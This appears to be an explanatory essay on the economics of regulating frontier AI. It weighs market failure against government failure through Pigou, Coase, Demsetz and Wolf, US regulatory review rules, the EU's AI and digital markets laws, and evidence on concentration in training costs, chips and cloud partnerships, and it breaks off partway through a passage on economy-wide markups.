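# Market failure and government failure in the design of AI rules

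## What are market failure and government failure, and why compare them?

Economists use the ideas of market failure and government failure to judge when a state should intervene in a market. A market failure occurs when voluntary exchange leaves people worse off than a feasible alternative would, for example because of pollution or monopoly. A government failure occurs when public intervention wastes resources or does harm, through poor information, bad incentives or weak execution. Market failure supplies much of the economic case for regulating artificial intelligence, and government failure supplies much of the case against it.

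Most of the dispute concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A few developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, make these models at very high cost. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least 12 companies with a frontier safety framework, a document that describes the tests and precautions a developer intends to apply as its models grow more capable. The count is only a rough guide to the size of the industry, since a company can write a framework without having a model close to the frontier.

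Several kinds of institution could oversee these companies. Competition authorities enforce antitrust law, which forbids monopolisation, harmful mergers and agreements between rivals not to compete. Legislatures can impose duties directly. California and New York require frontier developers to publish their policies on catastrophic risk, and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act has similar requirements, as Winter and Bullock (2026) note in *Radical Optionality*. A technical agency can test models, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence does within the US Commerce Department. Its staff have been reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), which raises doubts about the center's independence. The industry could also have a body like FINRA, through which American brokerage firms police themselves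 under government supervision. In July 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, judged that the industry and the administration could soon converge on such a body. Three months later Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, still found Congress and the president far from consensus on what government's role should be.

### Four ways a market can fail

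The idea of market failure is older than the term. Hardly anyone used the term before the economist Francis Bator did in 1958, according to *Market Failure in Context*, a history of the concept. Winston (2006), in *Government Failure vs Market Failure*, a survey of American policy, starts from Bator and gives the textbook definition that a market fails when its allocation of resources is not Pareto optimal, meaning a different allocation would make somebody better off and nobody worse off. Read strictly, this definition means that almost every market that has ever existed has failed. Winston admits this and would worry only when a market is far from optimal. Comparing a market with a feasible alternative rather than with perfection avoids the problem.

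Economists usually list four causes of market failure. One is market power, the ability of a firm with few rivals to keep prices high or let quality fall. *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI* (Bryan and Teodoridis, 2024) summarises the economist Daron Acemoglu's argument that developing a large AI model has such high fixed costs that only a few firms can compete.

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and that the price does not reflect. A lab that rushes out an unsafe model earns the profits of being first, while third parties bear much of the damage.

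Information gaps arise when buyers or sellers cannot tell what they are trading. Large companies that want to use AI often do not know how to measure its risks. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) treats this uncertainty as itself a market failure that keeps firms from adopting systems they would benefit from.

A public good is something people can use without paying and without leaving less for others. If one lab publishes a reliable test for deception in AI models, every lab can use it, so each has a reason to wait for another to fund the research.

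Arguments about AI safety rely mainly on externalities, the effects of a product on people other than its producer and buyers. Producing something makes society better off when v + e > c, where v is its worth to the buyers, c is the producer's cost and e is the sum of its externalities, negative if they are harms. A firm that ignores outsiders checks only whether v > c. Suppose buyers pay $400 million for a new model, the full amount it is worth to them, and it costs $300 million to build. It also has a 1% chance of causing an accident that would cost outsiders $20 billion, none of which the developer would have to pay, so the expected harm is $200 million. The developer releases the model because it expects to gain $100 million, even though society as a whole loses $100 million on average.

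How much of frontier AI fits this pattern depends on the kind of harm. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a study of whether insurers could make AI developers more careful, identifies two distortions. One is a race for market share that skews research spending. The other is shared reputation, because an AI equivalent of the Three Mile Island reactor accident would hurt every lab, including those that had done nothing wrong. The study finds far less evidence of distortion for product accidents and for frequent, minor accidents. "AI is a market failure" is therefore too broad a basis for a rule, and Bryan and Teodoridis want regulators to specify the precise failure they believe exists before they act.

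### When the remedy fails

For Winston, a government fails if it intervenes where it should have stayed out, or if it tackles a real problem when another policy would have produced greater net benefits. A rule that prevents $500 million of harm and costs $300 million to comply with leaves the country $200 million better off. But if a different rule would have prevented the same harm for $100 million, Winston would still count the first as a government failure, because it wasted $200 million. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), a paper on assessing AI policy, sets a lower bar, under which regulation fails if it misses its stated objectives or does net harm. The $300 million rule succeeds by that test, so people who agree on all the figures could still disagree about whether it failed.

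After reviewing about three decades of evidence, Winston concluded that government failure may cost Americans considerably more than market failure does. The evidence covers antitrust, patents, price controls and much else, and he did not conclude that every policy is ineffective. No one knows how far his findings apply to safety tests for AI models.

Writers on AI often cite nuclear power as a precedent, and it can support arguments both for and against regulation. In the 1950s engineers were working on dozens of reactor types. By 1962, Bryan and Teodoridis recount, the Atomic Energy Commission was accepting applications only for "proven reactor concepts", and the world ended up with light water reactors, which even at the time did not look like the most promising design for efficiency or safety. Winter and Bullock add that cheap nuclear electricity might have prevented deaths from air pollution.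 They also point out that nobody could seriously defend leaving the sale of nuclear weapons to the market.

*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes how the US government caused two of America's most capable AI models to go offline worldwide for 18 days in June 2026. An outage like that harms anyone who relies on the models. Whether it was a government failure depends on what would have happened had the models stayed online, which nobody could observe.

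### From Pigou to Wolf

The Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou made the classic case for correcting externalities in *The Economics of Welfare*, first published in 1920. He wrote that industrialists care about an investment's private net product, which is what it earns for them, and not about its social net product, which counts the gains and losses to everyone. When the two differ, self-interested investors put too much or too little money into an activity. A tax on a factory's smoke, equal to the damage the smoke does, would close the gap.

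Pigou was cautious about government intervention. He held that a divergence makes only a prima facie case for it, and that the next step is to examine whether the available authorities are fit for the job. He thought them "liable alike to ignorance, to sectional pressure and to personal corruption". He also argued that elected bodies had no special competence in industry, changed their members too often, looked no further than the next election and covered the wrong territory. His remedy was the specialist commission, whose expert members would serve long terms and be largely shielded from electoral pressure. He believed that better institutional design could overcome most of the problems of bad government.

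Ronald Coase changed the debate with *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). Economists had been asking how to restrain whoever does the harm, but Coase argued that restraining a factory also harms the factory, so the real choice is which harm to allow. In his example, a rancher's cattle stray onto a neighbour's crops. One steer destroys 1 ton a year, two destroy 3, three destroy 6 and four destroy 10. A ton sells for $1, so the third steer costs $3 in crops. If the law makes the rancher liable, he pays the farmer that $3. If it does not, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to keep the herd at two, and he gives up that money if he keeps the third steer. Either way, he keeps it only if the extra meat is worth more than all its costs, including the $3. (At four steers the loss reaches $10, and a $9 fence becomes cheaper.) The law therefore affects who pays whom but not the size of the herd.

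That result holds only if bargaining costs nothing, an assumption Coase himself called "very unrealistic". The parties must find each other, negotiate, write a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. When smoke drifts over a whole town, those costs can exceed the gain from a deal. Coase then considered the other ways of dealing with a harm, each with its own costs: bringing the activities inside one firm, regulating them, or doing nothing. A government can order what a firm would have to bargain for, but its administration is expensive, it is open to political pressure and it has no competitors to keep it in check.

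The options Coase described have counterparts in AI policy. Labs write their own safety frameworks. Tomei and colleagues want insurers, auditors, investors and large customers to put a price on risk. In 2026 the White House and several companies issued a voluntary joint commitment. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed it as a path towards self-regulation, though one that left questions open. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator under White House control. Coase suspected that economists overrated regulation, but he granted that it was most likely to help when a harm affects many people. A catastrophic AI accident is that kind of harm, and no developer can negotiate in advance with everyone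 it might hurt.

Nine years after Coase, Harold Demsetz used the term "nirvana approach" for the underlying mistake, in which economists find a gap between a real market and an ideal one and conclude that the market is inefficient, without checking whether any real institution would do better. He was criticizing Kenneth Arrow, who, as Econlib's *Harold Demsetz* recounts, was one of the economists who had taught the profession that free markets give poor incentives for innovation. Demsetz contrasted the nirvana approach with a comparative approach, which weighs one real arrangement against another. Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021) quotes the passage, in which he warned of three fallacies: that the grass is greener on the other side, that there is a free lunch, and that people could be different from how they are.

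Demsetz's charge is fair against anyone who moves straight from "AI labs spend too little on safety" to "create an agency". But a commentator who compares a clumsy real agency with a market in which lawsuits, insurance and reputation all work perfectly makes the same error. Cole (2013) argues in *Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis* that Demsetz made it himself in a paper on property rights published two years before the charge, which is presented as a comparison of institutions but analyses only one.

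When Charles Wolf of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, wrote *A Theory of "Non-Market Failure"* (1978; journal version 1979), economists had a fairly complete theory of how markets fail and nothing comparable for governments. Wolf set out to provide one. He argued that a market's shortcomings are a necessary but not sufficient reason for public action, and acknowledged that the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick had said much the same. Firms get their revenue from customers and ignore the costs that fall on outsiders. Agencies are funded by taxes and seldom face a competitor, so they drift towards private goals such as a larger budget. Wolf considered the question of which failure is greater "in general, indeterminate".

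### An argument in three premises

The economic argument over rules for frontier AI draws on three claims:

1. Regulation exists to keep markets competitive.
2. Markets left alone tend to concentrate, so that a few firms come to hold most of the business.
3. Ineffective agencies may create distortions of their own.

People who want more regulation rely on the first two claims, and people who want less rely on the third. The second and third claims can clearly both be true, so it cannot be that the second alone proves government should act and the third alone proves it should not.

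The first claim is about purpose, and a purpose doesn't show whether a particular rule will work, just as knowing that hospitals exist to cure people doesn't tell a patient whether an operation will succeed. The claim is also incomplete, because competition is only one reason for government to act. In Winston's account, antitrust policy and economic regulation deal with market power, while social regulation deals with externalities and poor information, and public money pays for services that private firms would not supply. For example, a rule that makes a lab test whether its model could help someone build a weapon is not meant to protect competition, whether or not the rule is wise.

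The second premise describes market shares, but a high market share does not by itself harm anyone. According to Econlib, Demsetz saw no reason for antitrust officials to pursue firms that had grown large through scale or better performance, so long as government did not restrict new competitors. Even if Demsetz went too far, somebody still has to show that concentration in AI does harm, and that a particular rule would reduce that harm by more than the burden it imposes.

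The third covers only ineffective agencies, and only the possibility that they may do damage. It doesn't show that a given agency will be ineffective. Governments can also act to make their agencies more effective. Winter and Bullock recommend that governments invest heavily in expertise, information and legal authority while holding off on strict rules, because a government that is unprepared when it has to act might regulate incompetently and hurt the industry without helping the public.

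The three premises together do not settle the matter either, because they contain no quantities. Suppose concentration and accidents would cost society $100 billion if government did nothing. A capable agency removes $60 billion of that loss with a rule that costs $25 billion in compliance, delay and side effects, so the total falls to $65 billion. A weak agency removes $20 billion at a cost of $40 billion, so the total rises to $120 billion. All three premises hold in both cases. The outcome depends on whether the rule removes more loss than it adds, and theory is of limited help in judging that. Wolf conceded that even for market failure, economists can predict the direction of an effect but rarely its size.

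## Does regulation exist to keep markets competitive?

Antitrust law exists mainly to keep markets competitive. Most other regulation serves a different purpose, and some of it is designed to keep competitors out. The difference is easy to see in American law because Congress added its controls on business in layers, each for a different problem.

### Antitrust, economic and social regulation

Congress passed the Sherman Act in 1890, when trusts (groups of companies under common control) dominated oil, sugar and several other industries. The act forbids agreements in restraint of trade and forbids monopolising a market, and the Supreme Court used it to break up Standard Oil in 1911. The Federal Trade Commission Act of 1914 created the FTC to police "unfair methods of competition". In a 1958 railway case, the Supreme Court described the Sherman Act's aim as "preserving free and unfettered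 competition as the rule of trade". Antitrust law therefore exists to keep markets competitive almost by definition. But in 1938 Congress told the FTC to pursue "unfair or deceptive" practices as well, and even a small firm with many rivals can engage in those.

Economic regulation goes further than antitrust, because officials set prices and decide who may enter a market. Congress began regulating railways in 1887, when it created the Interstate Commerce Commission, and states later regulated gas, water and electricity in much the same way. The usual justification is natural monopoly, where one firm can serve a market more cheaply than two.

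Suppose a town has 10,000 homes. A network of water pipes costs $3 million a year to maintain, however many homes it serves, and treating and pumping the water costs another $100 per home. One company serving everybody spends $4 million, or $400 per home. If two companies each lay their own pipes and split the town, each spends $3.5 million on 5,000 homes, or $700 per home. A monopoly is cheapest, but an unsupervised monopolist could charge far more than $400, since nobody can do without water. So a regulator licenses one company and caps its price near $400. The cap can't be $100, the cost of serving one more home, because the company would then lose the $3 million it spends on pipes.

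Controlling market power is the traditional "textbook" reason for government to intervene, as Hughes and Hall (1990) note in *Substituting Competition For Regulation*. Antitrust does this by protecting competition between firms, while utility regulation, as in the water industry, accepts a monopoly and supervises it.

Governments have also restricted entry where no natural monopoly existed. From 1938 to 1978 the Civil Aeronautics Board set American air fares and allocated routes, and it licensed no new trunk carriers (major long-distance airlines). Congress voted in 1978 to phase out the controls because it wanted more competition.

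Social regulation covers safety, health and the environment. Congress passed a general food and drug law in 1906, and in 1970 the federal government created agencies for the environment and workplace safety. Such regulation has little to do with market power, since thousands of competing dry cleaners can still contaminate groundwater with their solvent.

One way to tell these purposes apart is to ask whether the reason for a rule would still hold in a perfectly competitive market. The reason for capping water prices would not, but the reasons for limiting solvent and for making AI labs protect their models from theft would. If criminals stole a model and used it to attack a hospital, more competition among labs would not help the patients.

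A safety rule could be worth having even if only one lab existed and there were no competition to protect. When labs do compete, there is a good reason to prefer a common rule to voluntary restraint. Safety costs money, so a careful lab can lose business to a careless one, and a rule that binds both lets them compete on the quality of their models.

### What counts as a reason to regulate in Washington

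The White House's *Executive Order 12866* (1993) sets out the US government's basic test for when a rule is justified. Agencies may regulate only where a law requires it, where they need to interpret a law, or where there is a compelling public need, such as the failure of private markets to protect health, safety, the environment or the public's well-being. The order mentions competition in its definition of a "significant" action, which lists it alongside productivity and jobs as something a rule might harm. In that passage, at least, competition is something regulators should avoid damaging.

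President Clinton's order also requires agencies to consider government failure. They must identify the problem they want to solve, including any failure of "private markets or public institutions". They must check whether an existing regulation helped to cause the problem, and weigh the costs and benefits of the alternatives, including not regulating.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which reviews draft rules for the president, gives more detailed instructions in Circular A-4. The circular discusses three categories of market failure: externalities, market power, and inadequate or asymmetric information. The US environmental agency, the EPA (2010), lists the same three in its guidelines for economists and adds that the kind of failure often suggests the best remedy. For example, a label can help buyers who lack information, and a tax or a limit can reduce pollution. A regulator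 who treated every problem as a lack of competition would encourage new entrants even where they would not help, such as when factories are polluting a river.

Agencies can also justify a rule without a market failure. OMB's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* FAQ accepts other compelling needs, such as improving how government works, and allows agencies to consider fairness and human dignity.

The 2003 version of OMB's Circular A-4 is in force. OMB replaced it in November 2023, but *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (White House, 2025), President Trump's order of January 2025, directed OMB to revoke the replacement and reinstate the 2003 text. The economist Joseph Cordes, who peer-reviewed the 2023 draft, describes the reversal in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (Cordes, 2026). Under both versions, agencies should discuss the market failure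 that justifies a rule. The 2023 draft devoted more space to biases in people's decisions and to weak competition in the markets for goods and labour. Cordes accepted that a lack of competition is a traditional market failure, but questioned whether it is the rationale for the social regulation that OMB mainly reviews.

OMB saw so little competition policy partly because the 1993 order exempted independent regulatory agencies, including the FTC, from review of their individual rules. President Trump ended that exemption in February 2025, and OMB's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) explains how these agencies are to comply. However, antitrust officials do most of their work through lawsuits, which a review of draft rules does not cover.

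Executive Order 12866 is still in operation. OMB's *Pending EO 12866 Regulatory Review* lists a proposed rule, received on August 20, 2026, on fees for a program that lets foreign students work in the United States. But Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi argue in *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* (2026) that later orders have changed what the review does. An agency that wants a new rule must now identify at least ten old ones to repeal, and the savings must cover the new rule's costs.

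A rule that costs $300 million and prevents $500 million of harm, as in the earlier example, passes the 1993 test. To satisfy the 2025 order, the agency must also find $300 million of savings elsewhere. That calculation leaves out both the $500 million and the harm that the repealed rules prevented. This matters a great deal for a rule against AI accidents, because nearly all its value lies in the harm it prevents. An AI rule might be exempt, though, because the White House excluded regulations that concern national security.

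Fraas and colleagues give an example of benefits already being left out of published figures. In January 2026 the EPA issued limits on nitrogen oxide from gas turbines without putting a monetary value on the health effects. It had calculated that value for such rules for about 30 years. The agency cited uncertainty in the estimates. Uncertainty is a real difficulty, and a worse one for AI, but leaving out the benefits in practice counts them as zero. The three economists admit that earlier administrations also issued rules they favoured without adequate analysis.

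### The stated aims of AI laws

These orders bind federal agencies but not Congress, the states or the European Union, so the purposes of AI laws have to be found in the laws themselves.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, opens with findings that describe the benefits lawmakers hoped for from AI, in areas such as medicine and wildfire forecasting, and then their concern about catastrophic risks from AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. The definition does not consider a developer's market share. SB 53 also includes a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute, which could help competition by giving researchers and others access to computing power they could not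 otherwise afford. That plan is separate from the law's safety duties and is not the reason for them.

The first purpose listed in Article 1 of the EU's AI Act is "to improve the functioning of the internal market". In EU law, that phrase is mostly about trade between member states rather than competition. If each of the 27 countries wrote its own AI rules, a developer would have to satisfy all of them, and a single set of rules removes that barrier. The EU usually regulates product safety through its treaty powers over the internal market, so similar wording appears in laws on many products. Article 1 also lists the uptake of trustworthy AI, a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, including democracy and the environment, and support for innovation, with particular attention to small companies.

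The Digital Markets Act, which the EU adopted in 2022, begins with the same internal market and then goes somewhere else. Its goal is "contestable and fair markets in the digital sector". A market is contestable if a newcomer can realistically overcome the barriers to entry and challenge the leading firm on the merits of its product. The act applies to "gatekeepers", large platforms that other businesses depend on to reach customers. The law presumes that a company is one if it meets tests of size and reach:

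- annual turnover in the EU of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or a market value of at least €75 billion;
- a platform service with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU, a level it must have reached in each of the last three years.

A gatekeeper may not rank its own products above those of rivals, and it must let people install apps from outside its own store. A dominant search engine must share certain data with competitors on fair terms. These duties would have little point if ten search engines of equal size shared the market, and complying with them would not reveal whether an AI model is dangerous.

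The EU wrote these duties in advance partly because competition cases take so long. The European Commission began investigating Google's treatment of rival shopping services in 2010 and fined the company €2.42 billion in 2017, but Google's last appeal did not fail until 2024. Baer and Wheeler argue in *Too little, too late* that slow enforcement after the fact cannot keep pace with technology markets. This argument for acting early also applies to catastrophic accidents, which no later judgment can undo. But to act early, a competition authority needs to know about contracts and access to customers, while a safety agency needs to know what a model can do.

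Purpose clauses are weak evidence of motive, since legislators choose the words. The economist George Stigler argued that industries acquire regulation for their own benefit, and a company seeking protection is unlikely to want that purpose written into the statute. The clauses still matter because courts use them to interpret a law and critics can use them to judge it. Judging by these clauses, the claim that regulation exists to keep markets competitive fits the Digital Markets Act well but the AI safety laws poorly.

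A safety law can still change who competes. An audit that costs every developer the same amount burdens small developers more. But a test that customers trust can help an unknown company show that its model is as safe as a famous rival's. Officials have to include these effects when they weigh a law's benefits and drawbacks, whatever its purpose.

### Competition as a check on private power

Defenders of the premise can argue that dispersed private power is itself a safeguard, and that a safety regime that ignores it will end up depending on the goodwill of the leading company. This is a better argument than low prices, and it dates back to the start of American antitrust law. In 1890, Senator John Sherman told his colleagues that a people who would not accept a king in politics should not accept one over the necessities of life. The Supreme Court's 1958 opinion likewise credited competition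 with helping to preserve democratic institutions, as well as lowering prices and improving products.

The argument is especially strong for frontier AI. If one company controlled the most capable models, its regulator would learn what those models could do mainly from the company, and might need the company's models to check the answers. Ministries and armies that relied on its systems would hesitate to punish it. A safety rule does not solve this problem, because it works only if the government is strong enough to enforce it. Rival labs help because customers can switch to them, employees who object to something can find work elsewhere, and outside researchers with comparable models can check the company's claims.

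Competition between developers also limits the damage when government makes a mistake. During the 18-day outage of June 2026, anyone who could switch to another developer's model stood to lose less.

This makes competition a legitimate aim of AI oversight, though not the reason for safety tests. It also changes what officials should look for. While an economist worried about prices asks whether buyers are paying much more than a model costs to run, someone worried about private power asks whether any one company could defy the state, or whether a government could replace its main supplier within a few months. Four labs might be too few to keep prices low but enough to stop any one of them from dictating terms.

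The two aims can also conflict. Suppose a competition authority ordered a dominant lab to license its best model to every rival that asked. The order would reduce the lab's power over customers and governments. But if the model could help someone plan a biological attack, the order would also increase the number of companies an attacker could steal it from. An agency concerned only with competition would have no reason to object to the order.

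## Is the frontier AI market becoming concentrated?

The second premise, that markets left alone tend to concentrate, is partly true of frontier AI. Only a few companies can afford to build the leading models, and the cost rises every year. But these companies keep overtaking one another, and the price of a given level of ability falls quickly. *AI and the Economy* (2026), a survey of the economics, describes how AI lowers some barriers to new firms but also gives advantages to firms that are already large.

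*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) is the most useful account of these forces. When the first draft circulated in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, 16 labs had passed the original GPT-4, and Korinek and Vipra now described the market as fiercely competitive. They still thought that its underlying costs might push it towards concentration.

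### Training costs and the number of firms

Training a model is a fixed cost, like a water company's pipes, and running it is a variable cost, which grows with use. Suppose a model costs $3 billion to train and $100 a year to run for each user, and that its successor costs $15 billion to train. The average cost per user in the first year is then:

| Users | $3 billion model | $15 billion model |
|---|---|---|
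| 10 million | $400 | $1,600 |
| 100 million | $130 | $250 |
| 1 billion | $103 | $115 |

With the cheaper model, a company with 100 million users pays only $27 more per user than one with a billion, and a slightly better product could make up for that. With the more expensive model, the gap is $135, and the smaller company struggles to compete. But if its users also increased fivefold, to 500 million, its average cost would return to $130.

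Korinek and Vipra argue that rising training costs reduce the number of developers that a market of a given size can support, which pushes towards natural monopoly, while growth in the market pushes the other way. They did not know whether costs or the market would grow faster. They also point to economies of scope, since one model can edit text, plan holidays and check computer code, which spreads its training cost over many industries.

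Using data up to July 2026, Poleg shows in *The price of the frontier* that the most expensive training run now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times what GPT-4's did in 2023. That figure covers only the final run, and a lab also pays for experiments, synthetic data and models it never releases. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, but only a tenth of that went on the final runs for released models, according to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026).

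Revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic has kept up with computing costs so far. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue tripled in a year to over $40 billion, while its computing budget also roughly tripled. Anthropic's revenue has grown faster than its computing costs. If revenue growth slowed while training costs kept rising, the weaker labs would have to merge, stop developing frontier models or find a wealthy parent company.

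Scale is less of an advantage in frontier AI than in search, because running a model is expensive, not just training it. The research group Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025 and $2.7 billion on serving customers, against revenue of $4.5 billion. That is 91 cents of training and 60 cents of serving for each dollar earned. With ten times the revenue and the same training bill, training would fall to 9 cents per dollar, but serving would still cost about 60. Korinek and Vipra treated the cost of serving as relatively low, but at 60 cents per dollar of revenue it limits how far the largest companies can undercut large but smaller rivals.

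### Scarce chips, data and researchers

The market for the chips that train and run AI models is much more concentrated than the market for the models. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate from early 2024 that Nvidia had 98% of the market for graphics processors in data centres. Nvidia's share of all AI chips is lower because Google and Amazon design their own, and Anthropic uses chips from both. Even so, a new lab can make little progress without buying chips from one of these companies or renting them from a cloud provider that has bought them.

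A shortage of computing power puts newcomers at a further disadvantage. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the largest cloud companies' investment at nearly $700 billion for the year and found that it would not meet demand. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the world's capacity to produce tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand for them is growing about tenfold.

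When chips are scarce, suppliers favour customers who can commit to large orders years ahead. One cloud company wrote in a 2023 internal document that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips in bursts and could not sign long contracts. The document appears in the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report based on confidential material from five companies.

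Power is a further cost. A data centre that draws one gigawatt costs about $38 billion to build and equip, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. OpenAI was using 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, nearly ten times as much as two years earlier and enough to power about 1.5 million American homes. But a lab does not have to build all this itself. Anthropic and OpenAI own very little of the hardware they use.

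Data could favour incumbents in a different way. The developer of a popular model collects more conversations and uses them to improve the model, which attracts more users. This loop helped to entrench search engines, but Korinek and Vipra note that conversations are not the main source of improvement in language models. They also cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that the loop can help the firm that is behind if each extra batch of data adds much less than the one before. In *Is market power in AI inevitable?*, Gans separates the market for training data from the market for input data, which are the facts a model needs about the particular case it is handling. A hospital's records are input data, and they usually belong to the hospital, whichever model it buys.

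Training data has become harder for newcomers to get. By 2024, 79% of American news sites were blocking OpenAI's data-collecting software, while Google and Meta could train on posts and videos from their own platforms. Labs can generate synthetic data instead, but that takes more computing power, which is also a barrier to entry.

Researchers who can train frontier models are scarce, since few places outside the leading labs teach the skill. They prefer employers with plenty of chips, so buying chips helps a lab hire, and an entrant has to pay a premium. Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in 2024 for a deal with the start-up Character.ai that brought its founder, Noam Shazeer, back to Google. But researchers can take their knowledge with them when they leave. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which has since overtaken OpenAI in quarterly revenue.

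### Switching costs and ties to cloud companies

Korinek and Vipra find little of the network effect that makes social networks hard to leave, since people gain little when a stranger joins ChatGPT. Habit does more to keep users with one chatbot, as do flat monthly fees, which discourage people from paying for two. Companies that buy models through a cloud platform can switch more easily, because platforms such as Amazon's Bedrock sell models from several developers. Switching would take longer for a business that has built its software and working routines around one lab's products.

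The labs themselves face higher switching costs as customers of the cloud companies. FTC staff examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. According to public reports, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion, Amazon $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion. In return, the labs promised to spend a large part of the money on their investors' cloud services. Anthropic's 2023 contract with Amazon reportedly committed it to spending $4 billion over five years, and OpenAI agreed to make Microsoft its exclusive cloud provider. The investors also received shares of the labs' revenue and information about their finances and technology, while developing competing models.

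A cloud company in this position could ration chips to its partner's rivals, or use what it learns to compete with the partner. FTC staff listed such dangers as areas to watch and did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. Their evidence shows how the contracts work, but not how the contracts affected prices or market entry. The partnerships also funded competition, since Anthropic would have found it much harder to challenge OpenAI without billions from Amazon and Google.

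The UK's Competition and Markets Authority raised similar concerns in reports published in 2023 and 2024. It warned that firms controlling key inputs might restrict access to them, that companies strong in existing markets might distort the AI market, and that partnerships might extend the power of dominant firms. It also reviewed the same three partnerships as possible mergers. Between September 2024 and March 2025 it concluded that none of them fell within its merger powers, so it did not decide whether they were harmless.

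The exclusive ties have since loosened. Wealth Professional's *Anthropic files for IPO as AI giant nears $1T valuation* reports that by mid-2026 customers could buy Claude, Anthropic's model, on all three of the largest clouds. OpenAI has added Google and Amazon as suppliers. Anthropic also agreed to rent a data centre of about 300,000 chips from xAI, a competing lab, in a deal worth up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Having several suppliers makes it harder for any one of them to pressure a lab, although all the suppliers are very large companies.

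### Measuring concentration

Competition authorities measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all firms' market shares in percent. If four labs have 35, 30, 20 and 15% of a market, the index is

35² + 30² + 20² + 15² = 1,225 + 900 + 400 + 225 = 2,750.

On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a monopoly scores 10,000 and a hundred equal firms score 100. Under the US antitrust agencies' 2023 merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is "highly concentrated". If the two smallest labs, with shares of 20% and 15%, merged, the index would rise by 2 × 20 × 15 = 600, to 3,350. The agencies presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the index by more than 100 and leaves it above 1,800, so they would probably challenge this one.

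Five firms with equal market shares score 2,000 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, and the 2023 US merger guidelines class any market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. An industry in which only five companies can afford to compete therefore counts as highly concentrated, however hard they compete.

The index also depends on what counts as a firm. Korinek and Vipra reproduce figures showing that at the end of 2023 OpenAI had 39% of spending on generative AI, Microsoft 30% and Google 7%. The squares of those three shares alone add up to 2,470 points. But Microsoft was largely selling OpenAI's models, and treating the two companies as one firm with 69% raises the total to 4,810.

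It depends even more on what counts as the market. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing capacity that five labs were using at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip:

| Lab | Capacity (million H100s) | Share of the five | Share of all AI chips in operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 28% | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 26% | 10% |
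| Anthropic | 1.19 | 19% | 7% |
| Meta | 1.00 | 16% | 6% |
| xAI | 0.62 | 10% | 4% |

The index is about 2,220 if these five labs are the whole market. The last column instead uses Epoch AI's central estimate that chips equivalent to 16 million H100s were running worldwide. On that basis the five labs together contribute only about 330 points, and the total depends on how many other companies share the remaining chips. The estimates are also rough, since DeepMind's capacity could have been from 1.0 to 2.5 million H100 equivalents.

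The market looks more lopsided when measured by revenue. Anthropic took in over $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026 (Lipschultz and Metz, 2026). Park, citing documents seen by Bloomberg, puts OpenAI's revenue for the quarter at $6.7 billion, while The State of AI's *Industry & Platforms* estimates $7 billion to $8 billion from other disclosures. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much as the two American labs. Google is a large omission from these figures because its income from AI models is mixed with income from search, advertising and cloud services.

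None of these numbers measures market power directly, since a firm can also grow large by performing better, as Demsetz pointed out. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the supply chain, cites the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that broad national figures often do not match any market in which buyers choose between sellers.

### Has the whole economy become more concentrated?

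People who argue that markets naturally concentrate often cite evidence from outside AI. The best-known study is *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* (2020), by Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger. They estimated markups, the amount by which price exceeds the cost of making one more unit, for publicly traded American companies. The average markup rose from 21% in 1980 to 61% in 2016.

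Companies do not publish their marginal costs, so the three economists inferred the markup from accounts:

markup ratio = θ × (revenue ÷ spending on variable inputs),

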